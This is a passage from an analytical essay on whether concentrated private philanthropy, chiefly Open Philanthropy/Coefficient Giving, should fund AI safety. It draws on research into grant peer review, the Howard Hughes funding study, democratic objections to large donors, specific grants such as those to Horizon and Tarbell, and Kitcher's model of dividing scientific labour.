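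We cannot judge from famous successes how often such bets succeed, because nobody keeps a matching list of failures. Karnofsky replied in a footnote that these donors would probably have appeared on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in their issues, so he had not picked them from a huge field. But a few donors can make many grants, so the successes may still have been picked from a large number. Karnofsky also says that he chose the examples for the size of their effects, whether or not those effects were good.

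### An idea that reviewers disliked

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) begins with a grant application from 1980. Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research in the United States, to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but unanimously disliked the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought the new DNA had almost no chance of finding its matching sequence. The NIH funded the application but urged Capecchi to drop that project.

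Capecchi put nearly all his effort into the technique. Four years later he had good evidence that it worked, and the reviewers who renewed his grant wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for it.

The story supports the premise that valuable work can look hopeless in advance. It gives less support to the claim that only private donors will pay for such work, since the NIH, a public agency, paid for this project. The NIH advised Capecchi without forcing him to follow its advice, then judged him on his results. He believed his funding would have ended if those results had been poor.

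### What review panels get wrong

The argument works only if review panels make mistakes that count against unusual ideas in particular. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, looked for this bias in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 evaluators and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators and applicants did not know each other's identities.

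The evaluators marked down the most novel fifth of the proposals, those that departed furthest from existing research. They penalized proposals close to their own field about as much, by about one point on a ten-point scale. A little novelty, however, raised a proposal's score.

This is fairly good evidence of a bias, with some gaps. The researchers could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was. Their result on novelty rests on just 689 of the pairs, because they had the necessary details only for applicants from the host university. They also could not rule out that very novel proposals have worse prospects on average. Even if they do, a panel that scores proposals on their likely results may undervalue a proposal with a small chance of an enormous result.

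Other experiments have found that reviewers are inconsistent. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) describes a replica of the NIH's process in which 43 reviewers assessed the same 25 applications. The outcome seemed to depend more on who read an application than on what it proposed, and discussing the applications did not help. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Before discussion, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. Afterwards, it was 0.67 within each panel but −0.05 between panels, meaning that each panel had reached a consensus the others did not share.

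Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains that the NIH had eventually funded every application in that experiment, so the reviewers were trying to tell excellent proposals from good ones. But when 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, they also agreed little about merit, even though the agency had turned down half of them. Reviewers are better at recognising poor work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81–82% of the time for the poorer applications and 33–35% of the time for the best.

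Despite this disagreement, panel scores do predict results. Among about 137,000 project grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact papers, even among applicants with similar records. Scores therefore predicted high-impact papers better than ordinary ones, which counts against the idea that panels prefer dull work. But the data cover only funded grants, so they can't show what the rejected proposals would have produced.

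Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, the range in which the NIH now makes its difficult funding decisions. Within that range, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. Using the scores to pick half of these grants would have captured about 58% of the more heavily cited ones, compared with 50% for picking at random. Review panels seem able to weed out weak proposals but barely able to rank the strong ones.

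Private funders have the same trouble. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, gathered 134,991 reviews from Norway's state research council and three charitable funders. They estimated the reliability of a single review, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. It was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging several reviews cancels some of the noise, and a standard formula predicts how much. If one review has reliability r, the average of k reviews has reliability

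R = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.18, a funder would need 14 reviewers per application to reach a reliability of 0.75, which is commonly considered good. With r at 0.29, it would need eight. The four funders used between three and five on average.

Open Philanthropy's remedy was to let one well-informed person decide. A programme officer may spend months on a field and know far more about it than a panel member. But the Norwegian data do not suggest that expertise removes the noise, since reviews by specialists in the topic showed about 15% more disagreement than other reviews. One person's decision is still noisy, and there is no second score to compare it with.

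Karnofsky could answer that averaging would obscure the unusual judgements a funder of hits is looking for. He said he would rather have many individuals pursue ideas that excite them, with the better ideas gaining support over time, than have everyone reach a consensus first. That is a good reason to want many independent funders, but a much weaker defence of a field whose funding is as concentrated as AI safety's.

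Noisy reviews are also a reason to use lotteries. Fang and colleagues suggested that panels could identify the best fifth of applications and then draw lots among them, and noted that New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for its Explorer Grants. A public agency can run a lottery and explain the rules to anyone who asks, without relying on a donor's taste. A lottery would do less for very novel proposals that panels screened out before the draw, which Boudreau and colleagues' results suggest could happen often.

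### The Howard Hughes experiment in patience

The strongest evidence that freedom produces better research comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit. Azoulay and colleagues compared its funding terms with those of the NIH's standard project grant.

| | NIH project grant | Hughes appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Usual length | Three to five years | Five years, typically renewed at least once |
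| What the money supports | A project with set goals | A scientist, who may change direction |
| First renewal | As strict as any other | Lenient |
| After a failed renewal | Funding stops | Two more years of funding |
| Feedback | Limited | Detailed, from leading scientists |

The study followed 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 and, for comparison, 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields, who depended mainly on NIH money. After dropping people with no reasonable match in the other group, it weighted the prize winners so that their earlier records resembled those of the Hughes scientists, then compared how each group's output changed.

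The Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than the weighted comparison group and 97% more papers that ranked among the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse, allowing for the year, than their own least successful earlier work. People who take bigger risks should have more hits and more flops, but the extra flops would be hard to explain if the institute had picked rising stars and that alone accounted for the results. The gap in output opened only four or five years after appointment, by which time a three-year grant would have run out.

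The researchers could not assign appointments at random, and the juries may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. Hughes scientists also had generous budgets and published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers. The scheme admitted only scientists with exceptional records, which usually included at least one major paper of their own. In 2015, few people in AI safety could have shown a comparable record.

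A larger obstacle to using these results in defence of AI safety donors is that the study examined the freedom of scientists, who still answered to the institute. Donors, like the institute, are funders. Independence did help the institute offer such terms; the NIH, by contrast, has to spread its money across many institutions and defend its choices to Congress. But the study does not test whether a funder chooses better when nobody reviews the funder.

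### Counting the cost of failure

The sums in favour of risky grants usually treat a failure as worth nothing. On that assumption, a grant with a 10% chance of success beats a safe alternative whenever its success would be worth more than ten times as much. But some failures do harm. If success has probability p and value G, and harm has probability q and cost H, the expected value is

pG − qH

The essay's grant has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. If it also had a 10% chance of causing 5,000 deaths, it would still fail 90% of the time, but its expected value would drop from 500 lives saved to zero.

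In medical research, most failed grants produce papers that nobody cites, but a failed grant in AI safety might help a company build a more dangerous system or give legislators a bad rule to copy. Karnofsky advised funders to consider a project's worst plausible outcome and to investigate more carefully when that outcome was bad. But nobody has reliable estimates of how much good a success in AI safety would do or how much harm a failure would do, and both could be enormous. The claim that successes outweigh failures in this field is therefore a judgement, and someone with different guesses could reasonably reject it.

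### Whether foundations use their freedom

Freedom from voters and review panels helps only if funders use it to do something different, and some barely do. Since 2019, two of the charitable funders in Hesselberg and colleagues' study, the Foundation Dam and the Kavli Trust, have used the same criteria as Norway's state research council: excellence, impact and implementation. They could still choose different projects under those criteria, but they have not rejected the usual way of judging research.

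Much of the private funding in the Hughes study goes to people whom public funders also support. The study's early-career prizes come from five American charities, including Pew and Packard, and go to about 60 young life scientists a year. A typical prize is worth roughly 35% of an NIH grant, so a winner who wants to run a laboratory still has to satisfy the NIH's reviewers. Even the Hughes juries favoured candidates who already had NIH money, which they took as a sign of management ability. A handful of medical funders cannot represent all foundations, but the pattern fits Tuna's complaint that philanthropists underuse their freedom.

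Coefficient Giving has made more use of the freedom to take risks. It pays to improve the lives of farmed shrimp, which few governments would do, and Berger accepted in the interview with Smith that seeming weird has a downside. The organisation has also been cautious, as its slow start on lead poisoning shows. Karnofsky's argument does not require a funder to prefer risk, and Coefficient Giving still pays for well-tested work such as distributing antimalarial medicine.

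### The 2015 bet on AI safety

Tuna and Berger both cite AI safety as an example of using this freedom well. Open Philanthropy began funding it seven years before ChatGPT's release. Berger says it did so because it saw a low probability that AI would lead to an outcome so large that it "might shape everything".

Not everyone inside the organisation found this persuasive. Berger, who had joined to work on global health, was a little sceptical of the interest in AI. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she was glad colleagues were working on the problem, but that for a long time she did not fully share their urgency. She deferred to them, and growing evidence of AI progress later changed her mind. A committee that had to convince all its members, let alone the public, might well have declined to fund the work.

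Events since then have largely supported the choice of problem. AI has advanced very quickly, and Berger says his colleagues predicted events like the Hugging Face attack many years ago. He told Smith that the early bets had "aged really well". Berger has an obvious interest in saying so, but governments now hold a similar view. The United States, Britain and several other countries have their own AI safety institutes, and Open Philanthropy was years ahead of them. This is the best evidence that a free funder can act when others will not, but it is only one example, and a funder that picks several unpopular causes can expect one of them to become important sooner or later.

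It is much harder to tell whether Open Philanthropy chose the right projects. AI would have become powerful even if every early safety grant had achieved nothing, so the importance of the problem in 2026 does not show that the grants were well chosen. Judging a grant would require knowing what the recipient accomplished, what would have happened without the money, and what else the money could have bought.

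Berger's main example, Redwood Research, partly answers this. He says the infrastructure it represents would clearly not exist without philanthropy. Coefficient Giving gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025, and OpenAI's decision to bring it in after the Hugging Face attack is a sign that its expertise is useful. But helping to analyse a breach is not the same as making AI systems safer. Redwood also started only in 2021, so its success is not evidence that the grants made in 2015 were sound.

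Growth is weak evidence too. The expansion of the training programme MATS suggests strong demand, but the field's largest funder also backed it, and growth on a main funder's money is not independent evidence of an organisation's value. Even people who fully agree about the danger of AI disagree about whether Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 did more good than harm.

### Free to start, answerable later

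The Hughes institute reviewed its scientists before renewing their appointments. Each submitted five papers and a short research plan, then defended the work in person before a panel of eminent scientists from outside the programme. The first review ended 15.5% of appointments, and the second ended 28.3% of those that remained. Azoulay and colleagues found that a scientist's output during the previous term made no detectable difference to the first decision but a clear difference to the second.

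This matches the economic theory their study set out to test, which holds that people explore more when their funder tolerates early failure, rewards long-run success and gives them feedback along the way. Without the long-run reward, they could coast. The theory therefore supports leniency at the beginning but not a permanent exemption from judgement.

Hughes scientists knew that a review was coming and took more risks anyway. This suggests that the prospect of a later review need not make funders timid, as a defender of donors might worry. The design of the review probably helped. The scientists published an average of 29 papers in their first five years and showed the panel only five, so a few good results could outweigh many failures.

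Something similar could work for a funder's grants if reviewers looked at many of them together. Suppose that each grant has a 10% chance of being a hit if the funder is skilled and a 1% chance if the funder is unskilled. After 20 grants, the skilled funder still has a 12% chance of having no hits (0.9^20), so a bad run proves little. After 50 grants, that chance falls to about 0.5%, while the unskilled funder's is still 61%. The calculation assumes that grants succeed or fail independently and that reviewers can recognise a hit, which is difficult in a field with few agreed measures of success. Still, reviewers can learn much more from a record of 50 grants than from a single failure. In December 2016, a forum post called *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry out a study of this kind.

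In his essay, Karnofsky promised that Open Philanthropy would share the main arguments for and against a decision, the assumptions behind it and the process that led to it, even if readers remained unconvinced. But in August 2017 the organisation stopped writing publicly about its staff's personal relationships with the groups it worked with. An outside reviewer would want to know about these relationships because, as Karnofsky warned in the same essay, they greatly raise the risk of biased judgement.

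The Survival and Flourishing Fund generally does not follow up its grants, so it lacks the later review that was part of the Hughes scheme. The oldest AI safety grants have now had enough time to produce results that could be reviewed. Open Philanthropy made the first of them eleven years ago, and a Hughes scientist would have had two reviews in that time.

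## Whether private donors should decide matters of public concern

An expert review could show whether the early grants worked, but it would not settle whether it was legitimate for Tuna, Moskovitz and Tallinn to choose them. Citizens can object to a dictator appointing a central banker without consulting them, even if the banker is excellent. Political philosophers have raised this kind of objection to large gifts for years, and since 2023 journalists and politicians have made rougher versions of it against the people who fund AI safety work.

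### The democratic objection

The objection has four premises:

1. Decisions about how to make AI safe affect everyone.
2. People whom a decision affects should have a say in it, and a roughly equal one.
3. A large gift gives the donor far more say than other people have.
4. Tax relief makes the public a contributor to the gift, whether or not the public approves of its purpose.

Objectors conclude that a few donors should not settle these matters among themselves.

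Funding AI safety work gives a donor influence over which ideas people develop, which experts have jobs and what officials hear. This is less than the power to decide matters of public concern. If Coefficient Giving pays for a new way of testing AI models, for example, no company has to use it and no legislature has to require it. Some grants, however, come close to giving the donor that power.

Tax relief on donations is a weaker objection to private donors' influence than it first appears. Since 2026, an American in the top tax bracket has saved up to 35 cents for each dollar given, so a $1 million cash gift can cost the Treasury $350,000. The very rich often save a smaller proportion, because the deduction is limited by income. Someone who gives shares to a private foundation can deduct no more than 20% of a year's income and carry the rest forward for five years. A company founder with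 an annual income of $100 million who gives away $800 million in shares could therefore deduct $20 million a year for six years, saving about $42 million, or 5% of the gift. The founder also avoids capital gains tax on selling the shares, and the shares escape estate tax. The public therefore does contribute, but outsiders cannot work out how much for any particular donor. Even without the relief, the donors would still have far more say than anyone else.

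### Reich's two defences of foundations

In *Just Giving* (2018), Stanford political theorist Rob Reich finds it strange that democracies welcome foundations at all. A foundation turns private wealth into power over public life, answers to neither voters nor customers, can follow its founder's wishes long after the founder's death, and receives tax relief.

Americans were once more suspicious of large private foundations. When John D. Rockefeller asked Congress to charter his, he eventually offered to cap its size and let a group of public officials and university presidents veto its trustees. The Senate still would not pass the bill, and in 1913 Rockefeller got a charter from New York State without those restrictions. Today, nobody outside Good Ventures has a comparable veto over its board.

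One of Reich's two defences of foundations is pluralism. Elected governments tend to provide what the typical voter wants, which leaves people with unusual needs or beliefs poorly served. Many foundations with different tastes can fill some of those gaps, and they also stop the government from being the only body that defines the public good. Reich accepts this argument with a reservation, because those tastes are the tastes of the rich.

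His other defence of foundations is that they can discover what works. Politicians think about the next election and companies about their profits, but a foundation can spend decades testing an idea. If the idea works, the foundation can present it to the public, and a government can adopt it with democratic approval. This resembles the case for risky grants, but adds the condition that the donor pays for the experiment and somebody else decides whether to act on the result.

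AI safety funding is as concentrated as it would be with three equal funders, so it is hard to call the field pluralistic. A defender could reply that society as a whole is pluralistic, since the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz spend heavily against AI regulation and Tuna and Moskovitz are only one voice in the argument. That is a fair point about public debate, but this is pluralism among billionaires, and it does not help a safety researcher whose ideas appeal to neither camp.

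Concentrated funding does less to weaken the argument that philanthropy helps discover what works, because a single funder can run many experiments. But that argument requires that outsiders learn the results, including the bad ones, and that the people who judge those results are independent of the funder.

### Unequal influence, paternalism and the limits of discretion

In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), the political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that generosity can damage relations between equals even when it does good. Large donors gain influence that their fellow citizens lack over shared decisions. They can also act paternalistically by substituting their own judgement for other people's on matters those people are entitled to decide.

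The worry about influence clearly applies to AI safety philanthropy, but the worry about paternalism applies to less of it. Research that keeps an AI system from helping someone build a biological weapon, for example, protects people from others without overriding anyone's choices about their own life. A donor who decides that the public is wrong about AI and pays to change its mind comes closer to paternalism.

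Theodore Lechterman's *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2022) emphasizes self-government. It argues that citizens should together control the matters that shape their common life, so a private decision about those matters takes some of that control from them even if it turns out well. Karnofsky's defence of risky grants, which rests on expected value, does not answer this objection. But someone who thinks self-government matters only because it usually produces good results will not be persuaded by Lechterman, particularly if the alternative is a serious chance of human extinction. Much of the disagreement about AI safety donors is over whether self-government matters in itself or only for its results.

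Chiara Cordelli goes further and questions whether donors are entitled to choose their causes at all. In a 2016 essay on reparative justice, she argues that people who grew rich under unjust institutions owe part of their wealth to those the injustice harmed. On this view, giving that part away is closer to repaying a debt than to being generous, so donors are not free to spend it on whatever cause they prefer. In *The Privatized State* (2020), she adds that private bodies that take over public functions lack the authority to act in everyone's name, however competent they are.

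Taken strictly, Cordelli's argument about debt would count against giving a billion dollars a year to AI safety if schools or clinics had a prior claim to the money. A donor could answer that the people owed the money would also die in an AI catastrophe. But the donor would still be deciding what the creditors need, which is the discretion Cordelli disputes. More donors would ease Reich's worry about pluralism but not Cordelli's worry, since each of them would owe the same kind of debt.

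### The case for letting donors decide

The simplest reply, that the money belongs to the donors, is a good argument against banning large gifts, but it does not show that the public must accept whatever influence the gifts bring. The law would let Moskovitz spend a billion dollars on yachts, and it would be perverse to object only when he spends it on protecting people. However, none of the four philosophers proposes a ban, and many democracies limit donations to election campaigns even though that money also belongs to the donors.

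A better reply is that some causes need patrons because majorities ignore them. In the interview with Smith, Berger called such causes "non-majoritarian" and gave them as the reason Coefficient Giving spends so much on global health. AI safety was a clear example in 2015 but is less clearly one now. In a *Politico* poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). In an exit poll at the November midterm elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*). Once most people care about a problem, they have a stronger claim to decide what to do about it. Berger's argument still applies to work that few voters would think to ask for, such as research into how AI models represent their goals.

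Defenders of private donors can also point out that foreigners and future generations have no vote in American elections, while a donor is free to give everyone's interests equal weight. But the donor isn't accountable to these groups either, and future generations can't correct a donor who misjudges their interests.

The last reply is that the realistic alternative to these donors is a debate dominated by AI companies and their investors. Berger told Smith that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves", and that governments would move more slowly than philanthropy. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes most AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

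By election day, however, critics of the industry had outspent its supporters among AI-focused political committees. Gage puts the totals at $44.4 million for safety and populist groups and $27.9 million for the industry's side. This was political money from many sources rather than charitable grants. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, mentions AI researchers and a cryptocurrency investor among the donors. The figures also leave out lobbying, but they weaken the claim that the industry would face no organised opposition without one or two philanthropists.

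### A grant for technical research

Under these arguments, some grants are easier to defend than others. Coefficient Giving's $36 million grant to Redwood Research is among the easiest. Companies can adopt Redwood's methods or ignore them, other researchers can test them, and nobody has to change their behaviour because a donor paid for the work. The grant also fits Reich's discovery defence. Berger says that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, and that philanthropy can build up expertise that regulators can hire once governments are ready to regulate.

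Even here the democratic objection has some force. After a plane crash in the United States, a public agency investigates, with legal powers and a duty to publish. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI chose its own outside investigators, and a household that OpenAI does not answer to had helped pay for Redwood's expertise. Cordelli's worry about private bodies doing public work fits this case well. The remedy would be a public investigator rather than a smaller grant to Redwood, since Redwood may well have been the best help available at the time.

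### A grant that places staff in government

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them find one- or two-year placements in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks (Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*). Open Philanthropy was its initial funder. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" Horizon in 2022 and had set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows.

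The three senators leading on AI legislation under Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring companies to get a licence to work on advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. An Open Philanthropy web page listed "drafting legislation" among the things fellows would do.

Federal law lets non-profits pay congressional fellows' salaries, and other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, run similar programmes. But Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for full disclosure and asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby group paying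 for foreign policy experts in Congress through a seemingly independent foundation.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", did not select for belief in long-term AI risks and did not assign fellows to offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said it had played no active part in screening or placing fellows. But Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Senate offices stressed that elected members made the decisions and that senior aides supervised the fellows.

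That supervision matters because a senator can ignore a fellow or send one home, but an office with no other expert will find it difficult to supervise one. A senator who wants a second opinion might ask the RAND Corporation or Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two think tanks that host Horizon fellows. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that spring and had supplied almost all of the Georgetown centre's money, including grants of $55 million and $42 million. Both think tanks said that funders had no influence over their conclusions, and RAND gets more than half of its money from the federal government, according to the Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). Even if every analyst is honest, the fellow and both think tanks depend partly or mostly on the same funder.

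The influence also outlasts the placement. The charity adviser Founders Pledge tells donors in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that every fellow to finish the programme so far has stayed in policy or public service. It presents this as a success, and it is one for anyone worried about the government's lack of technical staff. On Saunders-Hastings's view, it is also a reason for concern, because ordinary citizens cannot choose who enters the pool from which Congress hires.

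Horizon and its critics agree on more than their dispute suggests. Zwetsloot said that government offices would ideally have their own permanent experts, and hoped that fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary. Congress had such experts until 1995, when it shut down its Office of Technology Assessment. Moran (2026) argues for rebuilding that capacity in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*. Reich's discovery defence supports the same conclusion. If the fellowships have shown that technical staff improve legislation, Congress should now choose and pay for those staff itself.

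### A grant for journalism about AI

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains reporters for three months and then places them in newsrooms for nine. Past hosts include CBS News, *TIME* and *MIT Technology Review*, according to its *Fellowship* page. In October 2026 the centre announced that it would also give newsrooms $10 million by the end of 2027. It started with $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast about AI, and $250,000 for NPR's reporting on power and influence, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*. Its grants over the previous four years totalled about $400,000.

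The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism gets almost all of its income from two funders. Manifund's page on the centre lists about $26 million in grants from 11 funders since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave $23.1 million (89%) and Jaan Tallinn gave $2.1 million (8%).

Tarbell has taken the problem seriously. Its director, Cillian Crosson, says that one firewall separates donors from the centre's work and another separates the centre from the newsrooms. The centre names donors who give more than $10,000, leaves fellows in control of their reporting and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. Kevin Roose, a host of *Machine Gods*, said that the centre had not interfered with editorial decisions when it worked with his co-host's newsletter, Platformer.

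These rules can protect a story once a reporter has started on it, but they have less effect on which stories newsrooms assign. The centre's priorities for the new fund include the leading AI companies and how those companies and allied political groups influence American politics. Those are good subjects that newsrooms may struggle to afford to cover. The influence of AI safety donors is also a good subject, but a newsroom hoping for a Tarbell grant has no financial reason to propose it.

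This grant is a bigger problem for the donors' accountability than the one to Redwood. Bad publicity is one of the few penalties that Tuna, Moskovitz and Tallinn face, and here they pay for some of the journalism that could create it. The overlap is easy to miss. For example, Gage's figures on election spending come from a tracker run by Transformer, an AI newsletter that the Tarbell Center publishes.

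Newsrooms that refused the donors' money would still lack a neutral source of funds. OpenAI has promised another $10 million, half of it in credits for its own products, to a fellowship programme for local newsrooms (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). An editor who takes money from both the donors and AI companies, and tells readers so, is probably in a better position than one who relies on either alone.

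These grants are easier to defend individually than together. The discovery defence assumes that a donor pays for an experiment and the public judges it independently. That judgement becomes less independent when one household pays for safety research, helps to train the staff who explain it to senators and supports the reporters who cover it. Even without a common plan, three programme officers could each make a sensible decision and together leave the public with fewer independent judges than it appears to have.

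### The political attacks and who makes them

In 2023 most of the criticism came from researchers who study the harms AI already causes. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that attention to human extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, firms with financial and personal links to Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy. Levine answered that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. In October 2026, according to Manifund, Coefficient Giving said it and Good Ventures would by default donate their stakes in AI companies to a malaria charity.

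The academics had their own stake in the argument, though not an obvious financial one. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction", had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, whose agenda competed for the same lawmakers' time.

By late 2025 the loudest critics wanted less regulation of every kind. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising President Trump on AI, blamed public distrust of the technology on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with extinction from AI. She traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange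 FTX collapsed in 2022. She called Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest funder and concluded that the movement had come from the top down.

Weiss-Blatt was right about the concentration of funding, and the sum is plausible, since Coefficient Giving expected to commit about that much to AI in 2026 alone. Her map is less informative about coordination, because it includes university laboratories and blogs that use similar language, and groups with the same donor and vocabulary can still disagree about what to do.

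The evidence is weak for Sacks's further claim that the money produced the public's distrust. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in their press, politics and economies as well as their philanthropy. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, the movement for using evidence to do the most good, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs. If the donors had shaped public opinion, the public's concerns should look more like the donors' own. Open Philanthropy replied that it believed in technological progress and supported nonpartisan work on AI's risks and benefits. Sacks's investment firm did not immediately respond to questions.

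Attacks on effective altruism grew sharply in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about AI. A Pentagon account called for "Americanism, not effective altruism". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had already condemned the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in February, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, questioned the independence of organisations that warn about AI. The Foundation for Freedom Online compared safety experts to a "censorship industry". Forlini interpreted the officials' campaign against effective altruism as a political attempt to discredit worries about AI before they led to legislation.

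Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts from that month and found that accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups had produced or amplified much of the criticism. He chose the posts by keyword, so his data can show who pushed the message but not whether they had agreed to do so or whom they persuaded. Johnston also has a stake in the dispute, because his outlet, Model Republic, belongs to a group that campaigns against AI companies. He concedes that many safety groups are well funded, that they deserve scepticism and that some of their critics have no known ties to industry. A later Model Republic investigation, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, found that more than 80 influencers had probably taken money to promote articles and that most of their posts did not disclose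 it. The articles mostly favoured the industry, and some attacked "AI doomers".

The motives of Sacks or the Pentagon do not make Weiss-Blatt's figures wrong, and Moskovitz's funding of warnings about AI does not show that AI is safe. Knowing who paid for a claim is most useful for judging how many people have made it independently. If ten organisations give the same warning, readers should give it less weight when they learn that one donor supports all ten. The same applies to ten influencers paid by one source.

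The critics also disagree about how the donors will affect the AI industry. Raji feared that they would strengthen the leading companies, while Sacks feared that they would stifle the industry with rules. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wants much stronger resistance to AI and considers effective altruism too close to the companies to provide it. When Smith asked Berger about the impression that Coefficient Giving was the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger said that it was "definitely not". Raji, Sacks and Williams have no forum in which to question him about that answer.

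## Whether a dominant funder narrows the range of ideas

Ten organisations that share a donor may give the same warning because the warning is right, or because the donor picked groups that already agreed. They may also have come to think so much alike that they would all make the same mistake. A field in that state is an epistemic monoculture, a term borrowed from farming, where a disease that kills one plant can kill a whole field of the same variety.

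From outside, a monoculture is easy to confuse with other conditions, so each needs its own test.

| Condition | What it means | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic monoculture | Members share so many assumptions and methods that they tend to make the same errors | Take the field's past mistakes and count how many groups made each one |
| Justified consensus | Members agree because the evidence is good | Show the evidence to competent people with different training and funding, and see if they agree |
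| Concentration of money | A few sources supply most of the funding | Add up the shares |
| Coordination | Members arrange who will do what | Look for shared plans, and ask whether people would choose differently without them |

AI safety funding is concentrated, with an index of about 3,300 for 2026, but this does not imply the other conditions. Laboratories can coordinate by agreeing to work on different problems, which makes the field more varied, while laboratories that have never spoken can make the same error because their researchers learned from the same textbook.

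The hardest distinction to draw is between real consensus and a monoculture created by a dominant funder. Governments now also take severe AI risks seriously, which suggests that the worry isn't only a product of one couple's money. But the couple supported some of the fellows and think tanks advising the American government, so the governments' concern is only partly independent evidence. People can also agree that AI is dangerous without agreeing on which research would make it safer.

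### Why everyone should not work on the best idea

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a group of chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule. Each has a better chance of finding it by taking X-ray photographs than by guessing and building models. Because the chemists are all rational, they all use X-rays, and they still have not found the structure. Each has made the best choice for one person, but the community would do better if some of them built models.

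Kitcher worked out when a community should divide. Suppose that a method's chance of success with n workers is p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is its chance with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly extra workers help. If at most one of two methods can succeed and there are N workers, the best number to put on the first method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k

With 100 chemists, p₁ = 0.6 for X-rays, p₂ = 0.3 for models and k = 0.05, the formula assigns 57 chemists to X-rays and 43 to models. The community's chance of success is then about 83%, compared with 60% if everyone uses X-rays. If there are fewer than 14 chemists, all of them should use X-rays. Above that number, half of any additional chemists should use the less promising method.

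This matters for a field that has grown as fast as AI safety, where spending was about $9 million in 2017. Backing a few favourite approaches could have been reasonable then but too narrow now, even if the funder's judgement is no worse.

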